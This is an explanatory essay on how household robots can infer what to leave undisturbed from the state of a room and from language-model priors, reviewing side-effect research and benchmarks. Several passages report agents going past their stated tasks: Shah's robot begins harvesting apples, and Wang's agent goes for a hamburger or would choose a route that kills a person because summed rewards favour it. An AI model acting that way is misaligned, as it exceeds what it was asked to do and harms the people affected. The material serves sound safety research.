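# Language model common sense as a guide to what a household robot should leave undisturbed

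## What a tidying robot is not told

A household robot that tidies a room must decide which things to move, where to put them and what to leave as it is. Its instructions usually cover only a fraction of this. For example, someone might tell a robot to clear a table that holds a vase, a stack of sorted papers and a dirty cup, without saying what to do with each. A human helper would probably take the cup to the kitchen, leave the vase or carefully move it nearby, and hesitate over the papers, which might be old mail or a half-finished tax return.

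Researchers have looked for the missing information in the home itself, which the people who live there have already arranged more or less as they like it. They have also looked to language models, which learn from large amounts of human text to predict and produce text, and whose output reflects much of what people usually want. It is still unclear how far a language model's common sense can substitute for evidence from the home.

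### Rewards and what they leave out

Many robots learn by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. The rule that assigns the scores, called the reward function, defines the robot's goal and is its only standard of a good outcome. A designer might give the robot at the table one point for every object that ends up off the table, minus a little for each second that passes. Under that rule, the robot earns the same point whether it moves a vase to the sideboard or smashes it on the floor, and it can earn all the points at once by sweeping everything off the table with its arm.

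*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box from one side of a room to the other, with a vase of water in its path. Later work keeps returning to this example. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance. A person who cares nothing for a vase still tends to walk round it, whereas a robot that optimises its reward will sacrifice anything the reward omits for even a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues argue that the designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", which still leaves someone to work out what those constraints are.

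Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, point out that a robot can predict with certainty that its route will break a vase and take the route anyway, because nothing in its reward function separates good consequences from bad ones. They imagine a robot waiter that earns one point per dish served, and more for serving quickly. Because it earns nothing for cleaning itself, it may track oil onto the furniture, and in its hurry it may knock over a cabinet of wine bottles. They explain that designers leave so much out because people have very many preferences about what should stay the same, and forget that they hold them because most are satisfied most of the time.

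A side effect is a change that the robot causes but its task did not call for. Some side effects are harmless. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) survey the undesired ones in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. One of their real examples is a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. They also observe that a robot may detect the scratch it has just made on a wall and still lack the information that the scratch is unwelcome. Adding sensors does not supply that information.

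### Damage, shared norms and personal preferences

The robot at the table is not told which changes do damage, which arrangements people generally prefer, or which ones this household prefers.

The main concern with the vase is damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish side effects that someone can reverse, such as marks on a wall that needs repainting, from those that nobody can, such as a broken vase. Some damage is less visible. If the robot shuffles the papers into a neat pile, it breaks nothing, but the sorting is lost unless someone remembers the order. What counts as damage can also depend on whether a thing belongs to anybody, which is why Amodei and colleagues want their cleaning robot to treat a stray candy wrapper differently from a stray cellphone.

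The dirty cup falls under a shared norm, a preference about arrangement that most people hold, because hardly anyone wants used cups to stay on the table. Other shared norms concern safety and hygiene, such as keeping cleaning chemicals away from food. People differ, however, about where to put the cup once it is clean. Some keep mugs by the kettle and others in a cabinet. A preference that belongs to one household and can't be inferred from the shared norm is a personal preference. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, use the example of shirts, which one person keeps in a drawer, another on a shelf and a third on hangers in a closet. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (2015) cites earlier work in which people had strong feelings about robots organising their personal items, which suggested that the robot should ask them where to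 store such things.

People agree only partly on where household objects belong. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people to drag the same objects into place in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. They scored every pair of participants by dividing the number of object-and-place pairings the two had in common by the number of different pairings either had used, so identical arrangements would score 1. The average was 0.27, with 0.33 in the kitchen and 0.22 in the living room. This measure is strict, since two people who agree about four objects out of ten score only 0.25, but a typical pair still placed more than half of the objects differently.

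When Fashae and colleagues asked people to explain their choices, common sense, meaning "where others would expect it", came up in only 7% of the comments on satisfaction and 15% of those on placement. Space and reach came up in more than half of the comments of each kind. The researchers interpret this to mean that common sense rules out absurd and unsafe options, and people then choose among the rest by habit and convenience. This fits the comments, but the participants were arranging a stranger's room on a screen, where they had no habits of their own to draw on. Their real homes might differ from one another even more.

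The balance also varies from object to object. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, asked 200 adults in which room they keep each of 15 everyday objects and how fixed its place is, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). Toothbrush, dish soap, pillow and blanket averaged 4.3 or more, while phone, water bottle and notebook averaged 3.8 or less. These ratings measure how settled an object's place is within one home, not how much homes agree, since a person may always keep the scissors somewhere nobody else would think of. In the study's simulated homes, however, objects with more fixed places also varied less between homes. A program that always guessed the most common room was right 78.4% of the time for the most fixed objects, and information about the resident's personality did not improve on that (78.0%). For the most variable objects, it was right 47.8%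 of the time, and the personality information raised that to 61.0%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, helped generate those simulated homes after training on the survey answers, so the percentages are a weaker guide to real households than the survey is. In a blind comparison, people still preferred the common guess to the personalised one more often than not, even for the variable objects.

The two studies suggest that a shared norm is generally a better guide to which room an object belongs in than to where it goes within that room. Li and colleagues asked about rooms, and for some objects the norm was largely sufficient. Fashae and colleagues asked about surfaces and containers within a room, and found low agreement. A robot that knows only the norm could probably take the clean cup to the kitchen but still open the wrong cupboard.

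### What the home shows and what text supplies

One remedy is to write down the household's rules for the robot. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for household robots, includes a tidying task in which a stored household memory specifies where belongings go and how to sort the waste, and the robot should leave objects already in their correct places undisturbed. The robot doesn't need to guess about anything the memory covers, but few people would write an entry about the papers on the table this evening.

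The state of the home when the robot starts, meaning which objects are there, where they are and in what condition, fills part of this gap. State-based inference is the attempt to work out what people want from the state of an environment they have acted in. Amodei and colleagues hinted at this idea when they remarked that side effects tend to disrupt a status quo that may reflect human preferences. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) made it explicit in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* and built an algorithm on it. A sorted stack of papers is evidence that someone spent effort on it and would mind losing the result. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room is evidence that people care about it, because otherwise they would probably have knocked it over by now. Dust on the vase is poor evidence of what people want, since it settles whether or not anybody wants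 it there.

The current state of a home is evidence about that particular household, which general knowledge cannot replace. A twelfth mug very likely belongs in the cupboard that already holds eleven. But the state of a home reflects only what its residents have had reason to do. A vase in a corner where nobody walks will be intact whether or not they value it. The state also includes tasks they haven't finished, so a robot that assumed every object was where the residents wanted it would leave a dirty cup on the table. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) criticises earlier tidying methods because they typically assume that the rest of the scene is in order, when in real homes some things are already in the wrong place.

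The other source is a language model, which is trained on a vast quantity of human writing to predict each next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. Predicting well requires learning the regularities behind the words, such as that vases break and dirty cups go to the sink. When asked whether to throw away a stack of sorted papers, the model therefore tends to answer much as most people would. A vision-language model also takes images as input, so a robot can submit a picture from its camera along with the question, but the model can judge only what the picture contains. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (2026) describes such a system on a TurtleBot 4 robot in a living room, where the camera had an unusual angle and a partly blocked view.

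A language model's text prior is its prediction of what people want before it has any evidence about this household. The word "prior" comes from statistics, where it means a belief held before seeing the data and revised afterwards. In *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023) recommend common sense to roboticists because it can guide the robot when nobody has given personal feedback, and reduces how much people have to specify when there is feedback.

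*LMPriors* (2022) contains an early test, using a task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of simple simulated worlds made of squares. In the task, an agent has to cross an island, and the reward function does not penalize walking into the water. Over 100,000 training steps, the agent entered the water about 8,300 times with the original rewards and about 2,900 times with additional rewards derived from a language model. Both versions eventually found the best route, so the benefit was fewer mistakes during learning.

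The text prior is most useful when the robot has no record of how a household treats an object. If a family bought its first vase yesterday, the robot has no evidence of how they treat vases, but the training text mentions many. The prior also helps with the dirty cup, because general knowledge about cups is enough to judge whether a used one is on display or waiting to be carried away. The robot cannot learn from it which cupboard is the right one, whose papers these are, or whether their order matters. The prior may also be wrong about the average household. Li and colleagues warn that household behaviour generated by a language model may reflect the model's assumptions rather than where residents put things, and they trained their model on the survey answers partly to correct for this.

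A third approach uses no knowledge of anyone's wishes and penalises every change the robot makes, but this also blocks changes people want. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe a robot that, when asked for coffee, might buy a cup rather than make one, because making it would have an "impact" on the water and the coffee maker.

The home and the text prior are often informative about different objects on the same table, and probability theory has a rule for weighing them where they disagree. Eight cases show how well this works in practice. In Shah and colleagues' toy rooms, the robot has only the state of the room to go on, while *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (Wang, 2024) uses the language model GPT-3.5 to judge side effects in a similar world. *Housekeep* (2022) asks a robot to find what is out of place without instructions, Wu and colleagues derive one person's rules from a few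 examples, and Kwon and colleagues send a robot to tidy a desk on which someone has built a Lego car. The next two cases are a comparison of methods for completing a half-arranged shelf and the 2026 systems that can abstain (leave an object where it is, or ask, when they are not sure enough to move it). The last, *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026), tests what happens when a model's default preferences differ from those a household asks for. The questions for each case are what the text prior got right or could have added, what could be learned only from the home, and how a robot might use both.

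## Inferring preferences from the state of a room alone

In *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, Lindner and Shah (2021) ask the reader to imagine walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. Most people would immediately be careful not to knock it down, even if they had never seen one before and nobody had warned them. The effort that went into building it is evidence that somebody cares about it, as is the effort that went into sorting a stack of papers.

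The algorithm that Shah and colleagues built on this kind of reasoning uses no text. In their main example, Alice has been moving about a room with a fragile vase in the middle. She asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase, which stands on the shortest route. The vase was in her way too and is still intact, which suggests that she has been walking round it. The robot can't infer her preferences about the room's carpets, since they would look the same whether or not she liked walking on them.

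### How the algorithm works

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. It usually requires a record of what the person did. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, uses only a snapshot of the room at the moment the robot starts, so it must account for everything the person might have done beforehand.

The designer first supplies a short list of features, such as the number of broken vases, whether Alice is standing on a carpet and which door she is at. A candidate reward function gives each feature a weight, and the score of a state is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights:

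r(s) = θ · f(s)

Here f(s) is the features of state s, and θ is the weights. A negative weight on broken vases means Alice loses points for every moment she spends in a room with a broken vase. The algorithm searches for the weights that best explain the state of the room.

This requires a model of how Alice would behave under any given set of weights. Shah and colleagues assume that she is noisily rational, meaning that she nearly always takes the best action when it is much better than the others, but chooses almost at random when the difference is small. The probability that she takes an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the total score she can expect from that action onward.

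Suppose Alice can reach her door by walking through the vase or around it, and that walking through it is worth one point more because she arrives sooner. If she is indifferent to the vase, she will go around it about 27% of the time. If she would lose three points by breaking it, going around is two points better, and she will do so about 88% of the time. After one crossing, an intact vase is only about three times as likely if she cares as if she doesn't. After five crossings, the vase has a 53% chance of being intact if she cares and a 0.14% chance if she doesn't, so finding it intact is strong evidence that she cares.

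The robot does not know which route Alice took. It therefore adds up the probabilities of all the pasts of a given length, T steps, that would have ended in the room it now observes:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past ending in s₀ | θ)

Here s₀ is the observed state, and the sum runs over every sequence of states and actions that leads to it. The probability of each sequence is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at each step, by the probability that Alice would choose that action and the probability that the action would produce the next state. The sum, p(s₀ | θ), is the likelihood of the observed room under the weights θ.

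The algorithm then improves the weights by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing them a little in whatever direction makes the observed room more likely. When each action has only one possible result, it finds this direction by counting the features Alice would have met in each possible past and subtracting the number she would be expected to meet from the same starting point under the current weights. It then averages these differences, with more probable pasts counting for more. In the vase room, no past that fits the evidence contains a broken vase, while a simulated Alice who is indifferent to vases breaks some. The difference is negative, so the weight on broken vases falls, and the next simulated Alice is more careful. When actions can have chance results, an additional term stops the algorithm from treating Alice's good luck as evidence of her preferences.

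Shah and colleagues also start with a mild assumption, expressed as a Gaussian prior (a bell curve), that every weight is close to zero, so a weight becomes large only if the evidence supports it. A more informed prior, including one that comes from text, could replace this one.

The result is a single best estimate of Alice's reward function. They also tried a version that draws many plausible reward functions, but it was slower and noisier, and they did not pursue it. That version might have suited a household robot better in one respect, because the robot could see which preferences were still uncertain and ask Alice about them.

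### Adding the inferred reward to the task

On its own, the inferred reward usually gives the robot little reason to do anything. The algorithm assumes that Alice was steering towards the room as it now is, so this room tends to score very highly and standing still is a good way to keep it. Shah and colleagues therefore add the reward for the stated task:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

The number λ sets the weight of the stated task relative to Alice's inferred preferences. The two are bound to conflict, because people ask a robot to do something when they want the room to change. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that if Alice has a messy room, the inferred reward will not encourage cleanliness even when the stated reward does. They describe adding the two rewards as a simple heuristic, and would ideally have the robot notice such conflicts and ask Alice how to proceed.

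Shah and colleagues tested an alternative to simple addition that starts the inference by assuming Alice's weights are probably close to those of the task she has set. It looks more principled but has a similar problem, because a task meant to change the room will predictably differ from the preferences that shaped the room. It performed about as well as simple addition, which was perhaps slightly more robust.

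Another proposal, which Shah and Krasheninnikov did not build, would split the inferred reward into the task Alice happened to be doing, such as walking to the black door, and the things she wanted to stay the same while she did it, such as the vase. The robot would keep only the second part and add its own task. Shah and Krasheninnikov expect that people largely share these background preferences while their tasks differ, so an algorithm could learn the preferences by comparing many people. The robot would then have something like a shared norm, learned from many rooms instead of from text.

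### Five toy environments

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in five small gridworlds. In most of them, the robot's stated reward omitted something Alice wanted. They compared the algorithm with three alternatives: following the stated reward alone, penalising any departure from the features of the starting state, and relative reachability, an existing method that penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. They tuned the trade-off with the stated task for every method, so the results reflect well-chosen settings, which would be harder to find in a real home.

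The table gives the results that Shah and colleagues obtained when the robot knew where Alice had started.

| Environment | Stated reward alone | Penalty for any departure | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple collection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
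| Batteries, full task stated | Succeeds | Succeeds only with a small penalty | Succeeds only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, only the door stated | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Room with far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the room with the vase, the algorithm gave broken vases a negative weight and the robot walked around the vase. The method was designed to produce this result, but both penalties also produced it, without any reasoning about Alice. The algorithm also gave carpets a small positive weight, because the routes to Alice's door usually crossed one. This was a harmless mistake, since nobody in the example cares about carpets.

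The toy train example shows the difference between changes the robot causes and changes that happen anyway. The train runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any departure from the initial state broke the train immediately, because the penalty applied to the train's location and a broken train stays in one place. Simulating the past gave broken trains a negative weight and gave no weight to any particular train location, because a preference about location would not have helped explain the state of the room.

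In the apple environment, the stated reward was zero. Three apple trees stood nearby, and the robot found two apples in a basket that had been empty at the start. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket, and the robot began to harvest them. A penalty for change could not produce this behaviour, because it can only discourage the robot from acting. But Shah and colleagues are unsure that the behaviour is desirable, because a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice set. For example, a tidying robot that found a few books in a box might start packing the rest.

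The battery environment tests whether a robot can recognise that using something up is acceptable. The toy train needs a new battery every ten steps or it stops, and used batteries are not restocked. There were two at the start, and when the robot arrives one is gone and the train is running. The stated reward covers both the train and the purple door in the easier version, but only the door in the harder one. Taking a battery is irreversible, so both penalties count it as a side effect. In the harder version, nothing in the stated reward outweighs the penalty, so the robots with these penalties let the train stop. The robot that simulates the past waits at the purple door and leaves it only to deliver the battery.

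The robot could infer from the state of the room that it was allowed to use the batteries, although the stated task did not include this permission. If Alice had wanted to preserve her batteries, both would probably still have been there. A household robot might reason in the same way about a half-empty bottle of washing-up liquid, which the residents have evidently been willing to use. If it treated every loss as damage, it could not use the liquid to wash up.

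But the algorithm reached this result partly by wrongly inferring that Alice did not want batteries. It also inferred, correctly, that she wanted the train to run, because the room fits both explanations almost equally well. Both preferences lead to the same action in this small world, but in a real home, a robot that believed the residents disliked batteries might throw away the spares. Human text contains plenty of evidence that people keep batteries to use them, so a text prior would probably have favoured the right explanation.

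Shah and colleagues designed these small environments to demonstrate the algorithm's properties. The results show that, under favourable conditions, a single state can contain enough information to infer some preferences, but they do not show how often a real room would.

### The vase that nobody walks past

In the last environment, the vase is on the robot's route, but no reasonable path from Alice's starting point in the bottom left corner to her goal goes past it. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight of nearly zero, and the robot broke the vase on its way to the door. With either penalty, the robot left the vase intact.

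Alice could have reached this vase, but only by going far out of her way. Suppose the detour needed to break it would lose her ten points in the earlier example. She would then leave it intact more than 99.99% of the time, whether she treasured it or had forgotten it existed. Because the vase is almost equally likely to survive in either case, finding it intact barely helps the robot tell which is true. Watching Alice for longer would also barely help as long as she had no reason to go there.

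When Shah and colleagues repeated the test without telling the robot where Alice had started, the robot behaved better and avoided the vase. It treated every possible starting state as equally likely, including some in which Alice began at the purple door and would have broken the vase by taking the shortest path to the black one. So as far as the robot knew, she might have had a reason to go that way and walked around the vase instead.

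This is encouraging, because a real robot will rarely know where anyone started. But the robot was cautious only because it considered journeys Alice had not made, and it would have drawn the same conclusion about an equally exposed object that she was happy to lose. The inference still depends on the vase being somewhere she might plausibly have walked. If the vase were in a locked cabinet, or on a high shelf that only the robot could disturb, few plausible pasts would put it at risk, and its survival would again be very little evidence that she cared about it.

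Households keep many of the things they would least like to lose in such places, where the robot has to rely on general knowledge. Wang later asked a language model to judge damage to a vase in a similar toy world, with no history of the room.

### What the robot has to be given

The algorithm depends on the features the designer has chosen. If nobody lists "number of broken vases", the robot cannot infer a preference about them, however many intact vases it finds. If the list is unrestricted, the robot can explain any room by supposing that Alice wanted exactly that room and had no preference among the alternatives. This explanation fits perfectly but gives no guidance once anything in the room has changed.

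The robot also needs the dynamics, meaning the rules for how the room changes with and without human action. These include the facts that apples do not get into baskets by themselves and that broken vases do not mend. Shah and colleagues note that without such rules it is hard to tell whether a person produced a given feature of the room. A robot that does not know that dust settles by itself, for instance, may conclude that Alice has been working to keep her vase dusty. The robot cannot learn these rules from a single observation, because it would see no change.

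The third requirement is the time horizon, T, which is how long Alice has been acting. If the robot assumes too short a time, it learns little, because one or two actions could have served many purposes. If it assumes too long a time, its conclusions about what to avoid stay reliable, since a vase that seems to have survived longer is stronger evidence of care, but its conclusions about what to do get worse. If Alice has gathered two apples and the robot assumes she had 100 steps to do it, it will conclude that she didn't want apples very much. In the battery room, the robot had to suppose that Alice waited until step 98 to supply the train, which hardly any sensible preference would explain.

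When the robot assumed the wrong horizon, its performance declined gradually towards what it would have achieved with the stated reward alone. Shah and colleagues warn that this may only hold in their gridworlds, because people in real homes follow plans that last for weeks. For example, a robot that arrived the day before Alice moved house might infer that she prefers to keep her belongings in boxes.

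The robot also needs to know Alice's starting state, or at least a range of possible ones. Treating all possible starting states as equally likely worked well in every environment, although it weakened some inferences. The penalty on broken vases became smaller, because in many of the possible pasts Alice never came near a vase. The mistaken preference for carpets almost disappeared, because the robot no longer relied on the few routes that happened to cross them.

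The method assumes that one person with fixed preferences arranged the whole room. Most homes have several residents. If one of them stacks the papers and another spreads them out, the state of the table reflects the preference of whoever used it last.

### Learning the features, and where common sense comes in

The 2021 successor, Deep Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, learns some of these inputs instead of being given them. Lindner and Shah explain that examining every possible past is impractical in all but very small worlds, so their method samples likely pasts. It works backwards as far as it needs to by alternating between two learned models, one that predicts which action led to the present state and one that predicts the state before that action. It then simulates forwards using its current estimate of the reward, and adjusts the reward weights until the forward behaviour matches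 the sampled pasts. It also learns its own features by training a neural network to compress each state into a short list of numbers. The forward dynamics still came from the simulator.

Lindner and Shah tested the method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, mainly on two robots called Cheetah and Hopper. From a single state, which included each joint's speed as well as its position, both learned to move forward, though less well than robots trained on the true reward. The Cheetah also learned roughly how to balance on its front leg from one state in which it was already doing so. The researchers had no score for balancing and judged the result by watching videos. For comparison, they cite earlier work in which a person had to compare 750 pairs of video clips to teach a Cheetah to run.

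None of these tests involved a home or a fragile object. The same simulated body was also both the "human" whose preferences the algorithm inferred and the robot that acted on them, so the robot could copy the inferred behaviour. A household robot would have to apply Alice's preferences to a different task. Lindner and Shah consider the approach promising for constraints such as not breaking the vase, but say their simple way of learning the models is unlikely to work for real robots.

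Rohin Shah had discussed the wider purpose of this research two years earlier, as a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI). CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019) lists two posts he wrote about the original paper. Shah saw the preferences a robot can infer from the state of the world as similar to "common sense" rules about what not to do. Vases are usually intact, glasses usually stand upright and laptops are usually on desks, and these patterns would not exist unless people cared about them. He thought inferring norms this way could become an important part of giving AI systems common sense. He did not want a robot to treat the inferred preferences as its whole goal, partly because it would then mostly leave the world as it was.

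He expected capable AI systems to learn the dynamics whatever anyone's values were, because the dynamics are facts about the world. He was less certain where the features would come from. Capable systems might learn these too, if there are natural ways of dividing up the world that any such system would discover. But the features might be closer to values, and seem natural only because people already use them. For example, a crack and a patch of sunlight both change how a vase looks, and a robot needs some reason to treat the crack as the change that matters.

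The features learned in the 2021 experiments do not settle this question, because the feature network learned them from a simulated body moving at random. That data contained no information about what people care about. Human writing contains a great deal of it, including that people mind when a vase is cracked but usually not when sunlight falls on it.

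## A language model as judge of side effects

A program can give a robot some of this knowledge by turning a language model's answers into rewards and penalties. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 25 text adventure games, in which the player types an action and reads what happens next. The games often ignore theft and violence and sometimes reward them, so the researchers spent six months marking the morally significant events in the source code. Their agent used a language model, GPT-2, to suggest actions and learned by trial and error which ones earned points. A second language model, RoBERTa, with extra training on everyday moral judgements, rated each suggestion as a short sentence such as "I steal the lamp." If the rating was bad enough, the program subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate of the action's value, which practically ruled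 it out. With the penalty, the agent's immorality score, which adds up the severity of its bad actions, fell from 3.13 to 1.90 per game session, and the agent got about as far in the games as before.

When the researchers' own annotations replaced RoBERTa's ratings, the score fell to 0.13, so RoBERTa was still missing a lot. It rated the wording of an action without information about the result, and pulling a lever sounds harmless whether it opens a door or floods a room. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that judging an action sometimes requires seeing its consequences.

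### Turning scores into rewards

In January 2024, Wang applied a similar idea to side effects, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. An agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid and earns 100 points for picking up a key and taking it to an exit door. A small penalty for each step discourages wandering. Some squares contain items, and Wang decided in advance what event each item causes. For example, stepping onto the vase's square causes the event "breaking a vase". The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating how much reward will follow each action in each situation and corrects the estimates with experience.

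The program prompts GPT-3.5 at three points. When the agent encounters an item, the program prompts GPT-3.5 to answer as "a socially and morally aware person" and rate the event from -10 (most undesired) to 10 (most desired). Breaking a vase scored -3 and killing a person scored -10. These scores become part of the agent's reward, so the designer no longer has to choose a score for each item.

The program also uses the scores before the agent moves. It checks the four neighbouring squares, and if the agent is about to enter one with a negative score n, it blocks the move with probability |n|/10. This is meant to limit damage during training, because an agent that learns by trial and error otherwise has to break vases to learn that this loses points. The protection is weak for minor harms. The program would always block a move with a score of -10, but with a score of -3, an agent that tried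 to step on the vase in ten episodes (attempts at the task) would still break it in about seven.

Finally, GPT-3.5 compares whole trajectories (everything that happened on the way to the exit). After every ten episodes, the program picks two past trajectories at random, lists the events in each, and prompts GPT-3.5 to choose the better result. The program then slightly raises the estimated value of every action in the preferred trajectory. Wang found that GPT-3.5 refused to answer unless the question described a hypothetical scenario in which one of the two results would happen.

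In the simplest world, the vase stood on the shortest route. The agent that used GPT-3.5 never hit the vase once it had settled on a route. An agent trained by plain Q-learning hit it in 215 of 300 evaluation episodes.

A score of -3 can keep the agent from breaking the vase, even though reaching the exit earns 100 points, because the penalty only has to exceed the points lost on a detour. If each step deducted 0.1 points and walking around the vase took two extra steps, the agent would lose 0.2 points to avoid losing 3. It would still break the vase if it would lose more than three extra points on every other route.

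### Ten vases and one person

Wang's second world has only two routes to the exit. The agent must break ten vases on one and kill a person on the other. Wang turned off the caution step for this test, so the agent had to choose between the routes by their rewards. Leaving out the penalties for steps, these are:

Ten vases: 100 + 10 × (-3) = 70

One person: 100 - 10 = 90

An agent that adds up the scores will kill the person, because four broken vases, at -12, already count as worse than a death. GPT-3.5 rated each event sensibly on its own and put killing at the bottom of the scale, but the question left out that the program would add the ratings together.

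Changing the scores would only raise the number of broken vases at which the problem appears. If a broken vase scored -1, the two routes would tie at ten vases, and with eleven the killing would again score better. As long as the worst possible event has a fixed score and small harms add up without limit, enough small harms will outweigh it.

Comparing trajectories avoids this because GPT-3.5 is given both lists of events together. It can choose any number of broken vases over a death without anyone having to decide how many vases a life is worth. When asked about the two routes, it chose the one with the broken vases, as nearly everyone would.

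Wang turned on the comparisons at evaluation episode 230, with ten training episodes between evaluations. By evaluation episode 530, the agent had not killed the person in any of the last ten evaluations. It is hard to tell how much the comparisons contributed, because Wang also writes that the agent was breaking all ten vases in almost every episode when the comparisons began. That does not fit the sums, which should have led the agent to the person.

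The repair is also incomplete, because a comparison raises the estimated value of the vase route without changing the scores, so further Q-learning will tend to pull the estimate back towards 70. The result therefore depends on how often comparisons happen and how much each one raises the estimate. A more thorough solution would fit the reward function itself to the comparisons, lowering the person's score until the routes were ranked correctly.

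A tidying robot could run into the same problem with less at stake. Suppose a language model gives -1 for leaving a cup on the table and -8 for throwing away someone's tax papers. A robot that adds these scores would throw the papers away if doing so let it clear nine cups.

Positive scores cause a different problem. The third world contains a shower, a hamburger and a change of clothes, and the agent's only task is to reach the exit. When the prompt described the agent as being in public, it avoided the shower and the clothes but went for the hamburger. When the prompt described it as being in private, it went for all three, because GPT-3.5 had given each a positive score. Wang reasonably presents this as evidence that the model understands how social norms depend on context. But the agent also took on tasks nobody had given it, because its reward function made them worthwhile, as happened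 with the robot that started harvesting apples in the 2019 experiments. A robot that is only meant to avoid side effects could ignore positive scores.

### What GPT-3.5 was told

To check the scores, Wang asked 15 people to rate the five events used in the experiments. For four of them, GPT-3.5's score was equal to the human average or within the spread of their answers. This is a lenient test with so few people and events, but it suggests the model had learned the shared norm.

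The exception was eating in public. GPT-3.5's answer was based on a restaurant, while some participants had thought of public transport. Because the situations differed, the disagreement is weak evidence that their norms differed. A score of -3 for a vase has the same weakness, since it refers to some typical vase. Wang suggests that future prompts could mention that the vase is expensive, fragile or someone else's, but the robot cannot learn from general text which of these is true of the vase in front of it.

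The improvement over plain Q-learning is weaker evidence for GPT-3.5's judgment than it appears. The plain agent lost no reward by breaking the vase, so a modest penalty from any source would probably have produced the same improvement. Wang tested neither a penalty for changing the room nor state-based inference, although both had protected a vase on the robot's route in the 2019 vase rooms. GPT-3.5 would probably have had an advantage with a vase that nobody walks past, because its score does not depend on where anyone has been.

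More importantly, a real robot has to notice the vase, predict that its planned movement will knock it over, recognise that this would be bad, and change the plan in time. Wang's program completed the first two steps before GPT-3.5 received the words "breaking a vase", and that phrase made the third easy, since few people would call breaking a vase desirable. A real robot's plan might be to wipe the sideboard from left to right, with no mention of a vase.

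Shah and Krasheninnikov's robot could predict that the vase would break but had no reason to avoid breaking it. GPT-3.5 can supply that reason, but in Wang's experiments someone else had to predict the consequences. Wang recognises this limitation and proposes asking the model to predict them itself.

### Hazards in ordinary household tasks

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models can do this. It places 388 hazards in 161 household tasks in a physics simulator. The instructions are all harmless. For example, a model told to put an apple on a plate may open the cabinet and find that the plate is stained, so it should wipe the plate first. At each step, the model receives images from five cameras, a list of the objects it can handle and a record of its earlier actions. It then chooses one of 18 skills, such as opening, wiping or pouring.

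Each hazard has a condition that the simulator can check and a time to check it. About a quarter of the conditions must hold before a risky step. For instance, the model should move a bottle of oil away from the stove before turning on the burner. The others concern what happens after the step, such as turning the burner off. The timing matters because a model that wiped the plate only after serving the apple would still leave the kitchen looking safe.

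One rule is to remove fragile or unstable objects from a surface before cleaning it, which is very close to the vase problem. But breakage itself is among the three rarest categories. The more common ones include fire, falling objects and contaminated food, so the results are better evidence about household hazards in general than about broken belongings.

Lu and colleagues gave the models three kinds of prompt. One contained only a general reminder to think about safety, another contained an instruction to list the risks and then plan around them, and the third stated the safety conditions explicitly. The table shows the results for three of the strongest models they tested. Some safety conditions had to be met before a risky step. "Precautions taken" is the percentage of these that the model met, counting only the risky steps it reached.

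| Model | Prompt | Task completed (%) | Completed safely (%) | Precautions taken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General reminder | 81.3 | 33.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | List the risks first | 53.8 | 33.8 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | Conditions stated | 76.3 | 67.5 | 94.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General reminder | 78.8 | 42.5 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | List the risks first | 75.0 | 52.5 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Conditions stated | 66.3 | 58.8 | 100.0 |
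| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General reminder | 76.3 | 38.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | List the risks first | 56.3 | 33.8 | 51.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Conditions stated | 83.8 | 66.3 | 91.2 |

The models took nearly every precaution when the conditions were stated, but fewer than a third when given only a general reminder. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks that they could deal with hazards only when somebody named them, because a stated condition also reveals the remedy. A model that reads that the stains must be gone before the apple goes on the plate does not have to judge whether a dirty plate is a problem.

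The middle prompt is more informative because it includes an instruction to look for risks but doesn't name them. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro took twice as many precautions as before. So it could predict many of the hazards, but often didn't do so unless prompted to look for them. However, GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks when it had to list the risks first, and the number it completed safely did not increase.

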